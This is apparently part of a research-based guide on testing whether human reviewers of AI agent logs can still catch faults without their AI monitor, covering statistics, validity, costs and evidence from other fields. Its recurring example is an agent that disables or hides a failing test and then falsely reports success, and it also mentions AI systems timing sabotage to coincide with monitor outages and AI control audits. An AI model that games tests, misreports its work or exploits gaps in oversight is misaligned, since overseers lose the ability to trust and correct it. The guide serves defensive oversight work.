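Suppose the team's hit rate falls from 50% in March to 47% in September, with false alarms unchanged and the sets rotated. The fall is about one standard error, so it is not statistically significant. But reporting that the reviewers have kept their judgment would be a mistake, because a 90% confidence interval for the September hit rate runs from about 42% to 52%, which is compatible with a loss of 8 points.

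An equivalence test asks a different question: can the company rule out a loss large enough to matter? It works in three steps:

1. Before the test, the company decides what change would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way.
2. After the test, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.
3. It reports that performance is equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the limits.

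The interval for the change runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 2, so the result is inconclusive. With a margin of 10 points, the same data would have shown equivalence. The company must choose the margin before seeing the data, or it could pick whichever one gives the result it wants. If only a decline matters, the company only needs to check that the lower limit is within the margin.

A small team will struggle to show equivalence within 5 points. Even if the average did not change, the interval would extend slightly more than 5 points in each direction. To have an 80% chance of passing when nobody has lost skill, the company would need more than three times as many logs per reviewer, or similar results from other teams.

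Trattner's study of health claims was inconclusive in the same way. After a median of eight days, 474 of the participants returned and judged 16 new claims without AI answers. During practice, one AI group had seen the AI's answer first, and the other had seen the evidence and made an initial judgment before the answer appeared. The odds ratio between the two groups was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.00 and a p-value of .052. The difference narrowly missed significance and an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points was inconclusive, so Trattner does not claim that either form of practice was better or that they were equally good.

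## Whether a pass predicts real oversight

Suppose the 20 reviewers retake the unaided examination after more training. They flag 80% of the faulty logs and 5% of the sound ones, which meets the target the company set beforehand. This shows only how they judge 200 prepared logs on a day set aside for the purpose, which isn't enough for the managers to conclude that they could take over if the AI monitor failed.

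*Validity* is how well a score supports the conclusion people draw from it, so a test can be valid for one conclusion but not another. A score of 80% might justify moving practice time from one type of fault to another, but not running the agents for a week without the monitor. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, described such conclusions as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

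| Inference | What the company would be assuming | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The 80% and 5% correctly sum up the verdicts | The answer key has errors, or the scoring rule mishandles "can't tell" |
| Generalization: from the score to similar cases | The reviewers would do about as well on another 200 logs of the same kind | The test has too few logs or too few types of fault |
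| Extrapolation: from similar cases to real work | They would catch about 80% of real faults during an outage | Real faults differ from planted ones, or people try harder on a test |
| Decision: from real work to an action | The company can rely on them as a backup | 80% is not enough, or they read too slowly |

More logs and better statistics help mainly with generalization. They do little for extrapolation, which requires evidence from outside the test.

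### Uncertain answers and unknowable ones

Even with a correct answer key, a score depends on how the test treats people who decline to decide. Forensic firearms examiners compare marks on bullets to judge whether the same gun fired them, and they may answer "inconclusive." Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a 2023 test in which about 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. The other three were harder:

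| Answer on the three harder bullets | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun (wrong) | 161 | 19% |
| Different gun (right) | 272 | 32% |
| Inconclusive | 407 | 48% |

The error rate is 19% if "inconclusive" answers count as acceptable, 37% if the scorer leaves them out, and 68% if they count as mistakes. For log review, the scoring rule should match what happens at work. "Can't tell" should count as a flag if it holds back the agent's changes until a colleague has looked at them, and as a pass if the changes go through anyway.

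When an agent switches off a test and reports that all tests passed, one reviewer may think it intended to deceive the user, and another that it lost track of its own change. No later event can confirm what the agent intended. The company could score reviewers against the majority view of a panel, which Scurich and Albright call consensus scoring, but this would only measure agreement with the panel. Asking whether the agent's report contradicts the log is better, because the answer can be checked. A pass is then evidence that reviewers can catch false reports, but not that they can recognize deception.

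### Faults that nobody planted

A case writer can only plant faults that somebody has thought of. Suppose 70% of the faults in real work belong to types in the test, and the reviewers catch 80% of those but only 30% of the others. They would score 80% on the test but catch 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of the faults in real work. A split-half reliability figure would not reveal this gap, because both halves of the test lack the same types.

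To reduce this risk, the company could ask outsiders to write some of the cases without showing them its list of fault types. When an incident exposes a new type of fault, the company could also test reviewers who have not heard about the incident by giving them the log before it explains the fault to anyone. Over several years, the reviewers' results would give a rough hit rate for unanticipated faults, though only for those that somebody eventually noticed.

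Planted faults may also differ from natural ones of the same type. A writer plants a fault by altering a few actions in a sound log, whereas an agent that hides a failing test may have spent an hour trying to fix it first. The record of those attempts could make the fault easier to find by alerting the reviewer, or harder by burying the evidence. Airport screeners caught fewer real weapons in covert tests than projected images of weapons, but log reviewers might catch more natural faults than planted ones.

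The company can check this by including 20 natural faults and 20 planted ones in the same examination and comparing the hit rates. The comparison would be rough. If reviewers catch some faults 75% of the time and others 25%, as in the earlier example, the two rates would have to differ by about 17 points before the company could rule out that the difference came from which logs it happened to choose.

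A pass also goes out of date when the company switches its agents to a new model. Before each switch, reviewers could judge 20 faulty logs from the new model, mixed with sound ones. Twenty is too few to confirm that reviewers still meet the target, but enough to reveal a fall from 80% to 40% in the share of faults they catch.

### Mammography tests and clinical results

Breast screening provides some of the most direct evidence on whether test scores predict performance at work. Radiologists take tests on mammograms with known outcomes, and their hospitals can later find out which patients from their routine work had cancer.

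In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their clinical results varied less from person to person. A laboratory test could therefore underrate people and exaggerate the differences between them.

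Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) found in *Screening Mammography* that ten expert readers in Australia tended to do better on the test than in the clinic. They point out that the radiologists in the earlier study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Part of the "laboratory effect" may therefore have come from losing a tool, which is what an unaided test is meant to measure.

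The Australian result has a weakness of its own. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, and readers would often catch those cancers on a second attempt even if they had not improved.

Soh and colleagues also measured how closely the verdicts in the two settings agreed. Their figures convert to a rank correlation of about 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. When five other readers judged one set twice under identical test conditions, the correlation was 0.54, so much of the disagreement between clinic and test was ordinary inconsistency.

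Evans's radiologists also did better on a test than in the clinic, where cancer was much rarer. Because test scores can be higher or lower than performance on the job, the company cannot correct its examination scores by subtracting a standard amount.

A test that misjudges everyone's level could still identify the best reviewers. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the mammography test scores of 83 US radiologists with their clinical records. Each radiologist judged one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them judged a fifth set about two years later. Over all five sets, the correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.15 for flagging suspicious cases and 0.14 for passing the rest. Neither differed significantly from zero.

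The results were better for sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see. The table compares these results with those of three earlier studies that Miglioretti and colleagues summarize.

| Study | Flagging cases that need follow-up | Passing cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin, 27 radiologists | No evidence of a correlation | 0.41 |
| Scott and colleagues, 39 UK readers | No significant correlation | Significant, moderate correlation |
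| Later study by Soh's group, 20 radiologists | Significant, moderate correlation | No correlation |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, 15 cancers, many hard to see | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, 30 cancers | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The studies differ on which skill carries over from the test to the clinic. The 0.46 may also be too high, because it is the best result from several groupings of the test sets. One set with 30 cancers, many of them hard to see, gave a correlation of −0.51 among 15 radiologists. Still, the pattern somewhat supports the earlier advice to remove faults that nearly everyone finds.

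### Why weak correlations are hard to interpret

A test can measure the right thing and still correlate weakly with clinical records, because the records are noisy too. The radiologists who took the first four sets had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer over three years. A radiologist whose true detection rate is 87%, the average in the study, could easily score anywhere from 74% to 100% on 26 cases.

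Random error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the work record)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4.

The company would face this problem if it compared examination scores with performance on faults planted among real logs. By the formula used earlier for airport screeners, scores on the 40 faulty logs in an examination have a reliability of about 0.48, and scores on the 12 planted faults each reviewer meets in half a year have a reliability of 0.22. Even if both measured the same ability, the expected correlation would be √(0.48 × 0.22), or about 0.33. With 20 reviewers, a correlation must reach 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the company has little chance of showing within half a year that its examination identifies the better reviewers. With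 100 reviewers from several companies, a correlation of about 0.2 would be significant.

### Blind testing in laboratories

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing about a test by giving people the same material openly and in disguise. *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) did this with up to 42 certified clinical laboratories, which had to measure lead in blood. The laboratories received some samples as an announced test and others from the same batches as if they came from ordinary patients. They got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

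In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on announced and disguised samples. Seven would have passed on the announced samples but failed on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories took special care with announced samples, although they consider most of the differences too small to matter clinically. Measuring lead is very different from reading logs, so the company can learn little from the size of the gap. But the study shows that a laboratory can pass an announced test even when its routine work is poor.

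Disguised tests are also possible where the work depends on human judgment. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, staff from a separate quality division create mock cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the center first studied how each section received its evidence so that the mock cases would look real. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock firearms cases over five and a half years. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

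That record is less impressive than it sounds because the center accepted "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer. Examiners gave that answer for 31% of same-gun pairs and 74% of different-gun pairs, and they correctly ruled out only 37 of the 143 different-gun pairs. Some of the items were deliberately poor, so the examiners may have been right to be cautious in many of these cases. Neuman and colleagues also did not give examiners the same items in an announced test, so their results do not show whether secrecy made a difference.

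The company's nearest equivalent is the set of planted faults among the real logs that reviewers judge without the summary.

### Effort and ability

A fall in the score between March and September may also reflect lost motivation rather than lost skill. The March examination was new and seemed important, but the September one may feel like a chore. Some of Liu's participants skipped problems after losing their AI help, and the Polish doctors may have been less focused without theirs. The company should still take such a fall seriously, because an unmotivated reviewer misses real faults too, but more training would be the wrong remedy.

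The company could distinguish lost motivation from lost skill by offering a randomly chosen half of the reviewers a bonus for correct verdicts in September. Suppose the team caught 50% of faults in March, and in September those with the bonus catch 49% and those without it 42%. Most of the fall would then seem to come from lower motivation. If both groups catch 42%, a loss of skill is more likely, although the bonus may have been too small to change anyone's effort. With only ten people in each group, the company would need several rounds to tell these results apart.

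After a reviewer has passed a faulty log and their verdict is locked, the company can also show them the ten actions around the fault and ask whether anything is wrong. It should ask the same question about some sound logs, so that the question doesn't give away the answer. A reviewer who now recognizes the disabled test still knows what the fault looks like, but may have searched carelessly or not known where to search. The record of which parts of the log they opened can help distinguish the two. A reviewer who still sees nothing wrong probably needs training, however hard they tried.

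### What a pass can justify

Scurich and Albright compare a proficiency test to the calibration of an instrument. An instrument that passes may still give wrong readings in the field, but there are no grounds to trust one that fails. A pass is even weaker evidence if the test is easy. In the commercial firearms tests, examiners usually get 1% or less of the answers wrong. People cite these results in court, but the president of the testing company has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. A company that needs a certain number of qualified reviewers may also be under pressure to make its test easier.

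A low test score is a good reason to offer someone training or review their work, but weak grounds for removing them from the job. In England's breast screening program, readers regularly judge sets of 60 challenging cases. Among 452 readers, 56 had scored far below their colleagues on at least one set in three years. In real screening, these 56 found an average of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the others found 7.9. The low scorers were weaker as a group, but the two groups overlapped so much that roughly a third of the low scorers would have found more cancers than the average reader in the other group.

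A decision about the whole team also depends on facts that the examination does not measure. Suppose 400 logs arrive each day and reading one without the summary takes 40 minutes. In seven hours, 20 reviewers can read 210 logs. If the agents keep working and the other 190 logs go unread, a team that catches 80% of the faults in the logs it reads will catch only 42% of all faults. Even if the score is accurate, the team may be an inadequate backup unless the company slows its agents down.

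### If overseers always have tools

A skeptic could object that testing people without their tools measures the wrong thing, because nobody reviews agent logs without software, just as nobody asks an accountant to work without a spreadsheet. On this view, the company should test the person and the tools together and spend its money on better tools.

The skeptic is right about everyday performance, but tools can fail while the work continues. Gan and Gan give the example of software that compiles even though the automated scanner failed to analyze it, so the developers can carry on without the check. A company that stops its agents whenever the monitor is down faces less risk, provided it notices the failure. If another tool would still be running during the failure, reviewers should have it in the test too.

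A tool can also work as designed and still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI monitor catches 90 of 100 faults and misses ten because it accepts the agent's explanation. A second monitor built on a similar model may accept it too. Together they would miss one fault in 100 if their mistakes were unrelated, but they will still miss ten if they share the same weakness. Reviewers who rely on the monitors' verdicts will also miss those ten, while reviewers who read the logs themselves have some chance of catching them.

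How much reviewers would add depends on how often they catch faults that the monitor misses. These faults may be hard for people too, so the overall score of 80% may be a poor guide. If reviewers catch only two of the ten, better tools may be a wiser investment. The company should run its monitor on every test log first and report the reviewers' hit rate separately for the faults it missed.

### When the work exceeds unaided judgment

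A more radical objection is that AI systems now produce work that no unaided person could judge. Researchers on *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, often with help from AI. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This seemed to show that people could get good answers from a model they had reason to distrust.

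*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the conversations and suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, they did best when they did not consult the model, and each further message was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. This pattern is only suggestive, because people would also ask more about questions they found hard. It also did not appear in the other half of the experiment, which used questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. Prior knowledge would have been little help with those questions.

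This strategy works at first but stops working as models improve. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows 30 of the answers, independently of which ones the model gets right. The person will correct about 30% of the model's 30 errors, or nine, so together they get 79 right without the person evaluating any of the model's arguments. If a better model gets 98 right, the same person will correct fewer than one of its two errors on average, and probably none if those are the hardest questions.

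Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, people who could question a language model got 69% of answers right, while the model alone got 75%. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They could research each answer online, and half of them also received research guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers tested only simple methods and older models, and they caution that the results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

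The reanalysis gives some support to both sides. If the gain came from things people knew and the model did not, an unaided test measures what they contributed. But that contribution shrinks as models improve, so the test may eventually stop measuring anything useful.

Much of research mathematics has reached that point. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Lean, one program that does this, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language.

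Lean checks the steps of these computer-checked proofs better than any person can, so it would make little sense to test whether an overseer can find a wrong step by reading them. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, a paper might announce a result for all networks while the formal version covers only networks without loops, and Lean would still accept the proof. A test could plant mismatches like this one and let overseers use Lean but no AI-written explanation.

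If a paper has no such proof, a specialist with several weeks might find an error in it, but most overseers would do little better than guess. Their scores would be near the bottom of the scale in both March and September, so the test could not detect a loss of skill.

The company can find out whether people can judge its cases without AI by giving a sample to the best experts available, with no AI and plenty of time. If the experts do well, it makes sense to test whether the company's reviewers can do the same in the time they have. If even the experts do little better than chance, the company should test whether its reviewers can use the checking tools properly and recognize when those tools do not apply. A log in which the agent disabled a test still belongs in the unaided examination, because a competent reviewer who reaches action 212 can see that it did.

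## What testing costs and what to do with the results

An examination takes up the working time of the same people the company needs for reviewing. Specialists have to write the cases, and a poor result creates more work because somebody has to act on it. Before it starts, the company should estimate how much work all this will take and decide what it will do if the team does badly.

### A budget for 20 reviewers

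Suppose each of the 20 reviewers works 1,800 hours a year, or 36,000 hours for the team. If a reviewer judges a log in ten minutes, a test of 200 logs takes each reviewer about 33 hours, or 667 hours for the team. That is 1.9% of the team's year if the company tests yearly, 3.7% if it tests half-yearly and 7.4% if it tests quarterly.

Someone also has to write the cases and decide the correct answers. At two hours a case, each set of 200 takes 400 hours. Two sets a year are enough for half-yearly testing if the two halves of the team swap sets in September, as in the rotation described earlier, and each half discusses only the set it has just judged. By the end of the year everyone has seen both sets, so the company has to replace them.

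| Half-yearly testing | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers judge 200 logs twice | 1,333 |
| Specialists write and adjudicate two sets | 800 |
| Reviewers discuss the answers, three hours each per round | 120 |
| Staff run and score the tests, 40 hours per round | 80 |
| **Total** | **2,333** |

The total is 6.5% of the team's hours, or 1.3 full-time employees. The reviewers can't write their own cases, so the 800 hours have to come from other specialists, who may be harder to spare. If the two halves of the team compare notes, the company will need four sets of cases, which will take another 800 hours to write.

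The reviewers' own share, 1,453 hours, is about 4% of their time. A team that normally reviews 400 logs a day would have to review about 16 fewer or hire someone. Thirty-three hours is more than four full days of reading logs, and by the last day the test would partly measure fatigue. Two hours a day for about three and a half weeks would be less tiring, but reviewers would have to not discuss the cases for longer.

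### Whether ten minutes a log is realistic

Ten minutes is an optimistic estimate. The outage example in the previous section used 40 minutes, and researchers who had people examine agent logs report times between the two.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts identified the decisive mistake in each of 184 logs of failed runs. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a log, including time spent resolving doubtful cases. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that an AI judge had already flagged, and still took about 20 minutes a log on a customer-service benchmark and 30 on one that involved writing code.

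Long logs can take much longer to read. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is about three hours of ordinary reading. The researchers considered it too slow for people to read every log in full without guidance.

These annotators had to locate and explain errors, which takes longer than deciding whether to flag a log. But they also knew that the run had failed or that a judge had found something, while a reviewer in an examination does not. The company should time a few reviewers on 20 logs before it commits to a schedule, because the budget depends heavily on the result:

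| Minutes per log | Team hours per round | Yearly | Half-yearly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 667 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 1,333 | 3.7% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 40 | 2,667 | 7.4% | 14.8% | 29.6% |

At 30 minutes a log, few companies would test everyone quarterly on 200 logs.

The figure of two hours a case has better support. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with software engineering experience marked the errors in 148 agent logs. A log took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate, or about 110 to 120 minutes including four rounds of verification.

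The extra rounds are hard to avoid for natural faults. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science graduate students looked for the step at which a run went wrong. Two students examining the same log chose the same step 40% of the time, and chose steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people inspect every step, which tripled the reading, and counted an error only if all three marked it and gave evidence. Planted faults need less of this checking, though the writer has to spend time making the rest of the log consistent.

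AI can shorten the work. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps to label, an AI model drafted the labels and two people checked each failed run in full. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ between 0.78 and 0.94. But both had started from the same AI draft, so the earlier warning about AI verdicts in answer keys applies. The company can still let AI handle routine work, such as changing every later mention of a test that the writer has disabled.

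### Airports that could not find the hours

*Aviation Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, examines the effects of a similar demand on a busy workforce's time. Airport screeners were required to spend three hours a week on refresher training, including one hour on reading X-ray images. That is 7.5% of a full-time screener's hours, almost exactly the share that quarterly testing would take from the 20 reviewers at ten minutes a log.

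In the last quarter of the 2004 fiscal year, 75% of airports averaged less than the required three hours of training. The security directors of 125 out of 263 airports said screeners did not have enough time to train during regular hours, mostly because of staff shortages, and some screeners worked overtime to do it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, had not included the three hours in the model it used to decide how many people each airport needed.

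The problem was still present in GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), in which staff at 8 of 10 airports said it was sometimes difficult to both run the checkpoints and complete the required training. The largest airports coped by scheduling much of the training for the slow travel seasons. These figures are for training, not testing, and an oversight team may have more control over its workload than an airport has. But a company that announces a testing program without adding the hours to its staffing plan will probably have the same difficulty.

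### Ways to spend less

The company could test ten randomly chosen reviewers instead of 20, or test all 20 on 100 logs each. Either change halves the reviewers' hours but makes the team's average less precise, so the hit rate would have to fall from 50% to about 41%, instead of 44%, before the company could be confident of a decline. Shorter tests give everyone some practice, while testing half the team leaves the other half as an untested comparison group.

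Giving up individual scores saves far more time. Under the formula used for airport screeners, a score reliable enough for decisions about one person requires about 386 faults. With faults in 20% of the logs, that means 1,930 logs and 322 hours per reviewer, or 18% of a working year, for a single round. A company that only wants to know how the team is doing can manage with a tenth of that or less.

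Scoring live work saves less time than one might expect, even though someone has to review those logs anyway. Under the procedure described earlier, a second reviewer checks each log with the usual assistance. That second review is the normal check, so the unaided reading is extra work, and it takes 400 hours for 2,400 logs. Adjudicators could settle the answers for a random 100 of the logs that the unaided reviewers approved, but if the team missed half of about 43 severe false reports, that sample would contain only about one of the missed reports. The company would therefore learn almost nothing about the hit rate without planting faults. Planting 240 adds 480 hours of preparation and 40 of reading, for a total of 920 hours, compared with 1,067 for a round of the examination, including one case set. The main reason to score live work is that it shows how people judge under ordinary conditions.

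Companies could also share case sets and divide the cost of writing them. This would work best for common faults such as disabled tests, since few companies would want to share logs that reveal their own code.

### Why an organization may spend too little

Even a company that has done these sums correctly may decide not to keep its reviewers in practice. Gan and Gan use a model to explain why. In it, an organization pays for practice and training, bears the full cost of missed errors, and minimizes the total. The table shows what happens when the automated checker fails after working for a long time. The checker's quality is measured by its own d′², and the false-alarm rate is always 5%.

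| Checker's quality | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Human skill adds little to a very good checker. Suppose training raises a team's skill from 2 to 3 on the d′² scale. In the model, this increases detection by 12 percentage points with no checker, 7.5 points with the weakest checker, and about 0.1 points with the best. The organization pays for training all the time but gets most of the benefit only when the checker fails, so it buys less training when it has a better checker.

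This is reasonable by the organization's own standard. Over a long period that includes failures, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During failures alone, the organization with the best checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether this trade is acceptable depends on whether errors during a failure do more damage than others, which they might if an attacker or a misbehaving AI system could choose when to act.

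An organization that wants protection during failures can set a floor, for example that its people must always be able to detect at least 50% of errors without the checker. In the model, this floor adds no cost with the two weaker checkers because the organization already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807, which is still much lower than the cost of 1.203 with the middle checker.

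Underinvestment is worse when others bear some of the damage. With the middle checker, an organization that bears all the harm from missed errors detects 50% of errors when the checker fails, while one that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23%.

All these numbers come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration rather than estimating them from any workplace. They assume, for instance, that 15% of skill disappears each period and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, which is much more than most companies would tolerate. If failures were rarer, the organization would have even less reason to pay for practice. The percentages could be very different for real reviewers, but the incentive exists wherever human skill adds less as the tool improves.

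Staff turnover can add to the problem. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers can take their skill to another employer. If workers care little about how much a job teaches them, the firm invests less in their skill than it would if they could not leave, but it may invest more to attract workers who care a great deal. This is theory too, but it suggests that a company could present unaided practice to its reviewers as a benefit of the job.

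### What to do after a poor result

The company should begin with a second test on new logs, bearing in mind that low scores tend to rise a little by chance.

If a reviewer retakes the test without training in between, the company should average the attempts instead of taking the best one, because repeated attempts favor people near the pass mark. A reviewer whose true ability is exactly at the mark has a 50% chance of passing a single attempt but an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three. Someone whose ability is one standard error below the mark has a 16% chance on each attempt and a 40% chance over three. If the reviewer has had training since the last test, the company should count only the new test. TSA screeners who fail part of their annual review get remedial training and another attempt, and GAO reports that they can lose their position after two or, in some cases, three failures.

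If the team's score is still low, the company should check which faults people missed. A team that catches 70% of hidden test failures but only 25% of false reports of success needs practice in comparing the agent's claims with the log. The company can use scores for each step of a diagnosis to identify the weakness more precisely. If the team does well in examinations but poorly on live logs, more practice may not help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and making sure that reviewers do not benefit when the agent's work is approved.

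In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm that cares only about having a fallback should give the most hands-on work to its least skilled people, who have the most to gain. Competition for staff shifts that work toward more skilled people. An oversight team that expects to rely on all its reviewers during an outage has reason to give practice to its weakest reviewers first.

To keep the skill from fading again, Gan and Gan suggest copying the structure of the rules for nuclear reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how much checking reviewers need to meet the detection target, not on a set number of hours. The quota of ten unaided logs a month for each of the 20 reviewers is therefore a first guess. If the team meets the target in September, the quota was enough, and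 if it falls short, the company can try 20 logs each. At ten minutes a log, the ten-log quota takes the team at most 400 hours a year.

Teams can also build practice into the work in other ways. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces that require a set number of unaided cases before giving someone access to the AI. They also mention the oil company Shell, which has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. An oversight team could have new reviewers judge 100 raw logs before they see their first summary.

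Returning to work under supervision is useful after an absence as well as after a failed test. TSA requires it in some form after 15 consecutive days away from screening, with longer training for longer absences. In log review, the reviewer could keep judging logs while a colleague checks each verdict before it takes effect. This requires a second reading of each log, but it keeps the reviewer in practice, whereas removing them from the queue would not.

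### Substitutes for human skill

Training reviewers takes months, and the monitor could fail in the meantime. The company may also find a cheaper way to get the same protection without improving its reviewers.

| Substitute | Effect if the monitor fails | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second, independent checker | The team keeps some automated help | Both checkers miss the same faults |
| More false alarms | The same people catch more faults | Nobody has time to investigate the flags |
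| Delayed decisions | Work waits until the monitor returns | The delay does harm, or the backlog becomes too large |
| Suspension of the service | The agents cause no new faults | Customers depend on the service |

A second checker can greatly improve detection. If the checker from the earlier scoring example were still running as a backup, the 20 reviewers would detect 91.1% of faults instead of 50%, enough to meet a 90% target with the skill they already have. This holds only if the backup makes different mistakes from the reviewers and keeps working when the monitor fails. A copy of the monitor's model from the same supplier might fail on the same day.

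Accepting more false alarms requires no new software. In Gan and Gan's model, the organization with the best checker and the least practiced people detects 21.5% of errors when the checker fails. If it lets the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, it detects 50.6%. The same change roughly halves the trained skill that a 90% target requires, from 8.31 to 4.26. As explained earlier, people would have many more flags to investigate, and the real gain may be smaller.

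Delay and suspension do not depend on anyone's judgment, apart from the decision to use them. At 400 logs a day, a three-day outage leaves 1,200 logs waiting, which may be acceptable for internal software but impossible for an agent that answers emergency calls. The company can also have reviewers read the logs of urgent changes while it holds back the other changes.

The stricter the target, the more the company will have to rely on these substitutes. To detect 99% of faults with a 5% false alarm rate, the team would need a trained skill of 15.5, which is more than six times what it has and which no realistic amount of practice is likely to achieve.

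### How companies can misuse the scores

Once managers care about a score, people will find ways to raise it. In 2015, after feedback from screeners, TSA split its annual review into quarterly parts, moved the practical tests to realistic settings such as unused checkpoint lanes, and let screeners do up to two practice runs before the scored one. Managers and training staff then noticed better results. Staff at 7 of the 10 airports in GAO's audit considered the changes an improvement, and the changes may have made the test fairer by calming screeners' nerves. But a screener who has just rehearsed the task twice will do better whether or not they have become better at finding weapons, so the results from before and after the change are not comparable.

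Coaching does more damage when it teaches people the test's particular faults. If a team leader drills reviewers on disabled tests because the last examination was full of them, the hit rate will rise without the reviewers getting better at catching a forged result file. The company can detect this by testing reviewers on some types of fault that it keeps out of training. A large gain on the familiar types and none on the others suggests coaching.

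Punishing low scorers is unfair as well as unhelpful. Suppose all 20 reviewers are equally skilled and would each catch 50% of faults in the long run. On a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound logs, their scores will differ by chance, and the lowest will on average correspond to a hit rate of about 32%. A manager who fired the bottom scorer each round would be firing people at random. The remaining reviewers would also have a strong reason to share answers. According to GAO, even TSA's covert tests cannot serve on their own as a full measure of an individual screener's performance.

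Overseers can also be certified without having the ability the certificate is supposed to show. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company meets the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. An auditor could tick off items such as "has received adequate training," or could test whether overseers detect bad outputs and step in. Checklists are cheap, but they can lead people to assume that oversight works. Testing provides evidence, though it requires time and experts, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where the checklist leaves doubt.

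Staff at nine of the airports told GAO that screeners learned about some changes in procedure from a binder and signed a statement that they had read it. Screeners said this did not ensure that they understood how to apply the changes.

A certificate for log reviewers would be less misleading if it listed the test date, the assistance removed, the types of fault tested, both error rates and the AI model that produced the logs. It should also expire no later than when the company switches its agents to a new model.

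### When testing is worth the price

Suppose the monitor is down for five days a year, 400 logs arrive each day and 1% are faulty. Reviewers then face 20 faulty logs a year without help. If testing and the practice that follows raise their hit rate from 40% to 55%, they will catch three more faults. The half-yearly tests take 2,333 hours and the practice quota up to 400, so each additional fault caught requires up to roughly 900 hours of work.

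That is worthwhile if a missed fault could expose customers' medical records, but clearly not if someone would just have to spend an afternoon repairing a web page. The calculation leaves out the faults that the monitor misses but better reviewers catch on ordinary days, when the monitor is running. Ordinary days are much more common, so this benefit could be larger, but only if reviewers read enough of the logs that the monitor passes.

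Testing is most justified where an organization's safety plan depends on human judgment. Gan and Gan cite AI control protocols, in which a trusted but weaker AI model selects suspicious outputs of a stronger one and people audit a limited number of them. Such plans usually assume that an audit will reveal any sabotage. Planting sabotage in a test measures how often auditors catch it. Testing also makes sense for agents that move money, change security settings or release software that is hard to recall, provided the work continues when the monitor fails.

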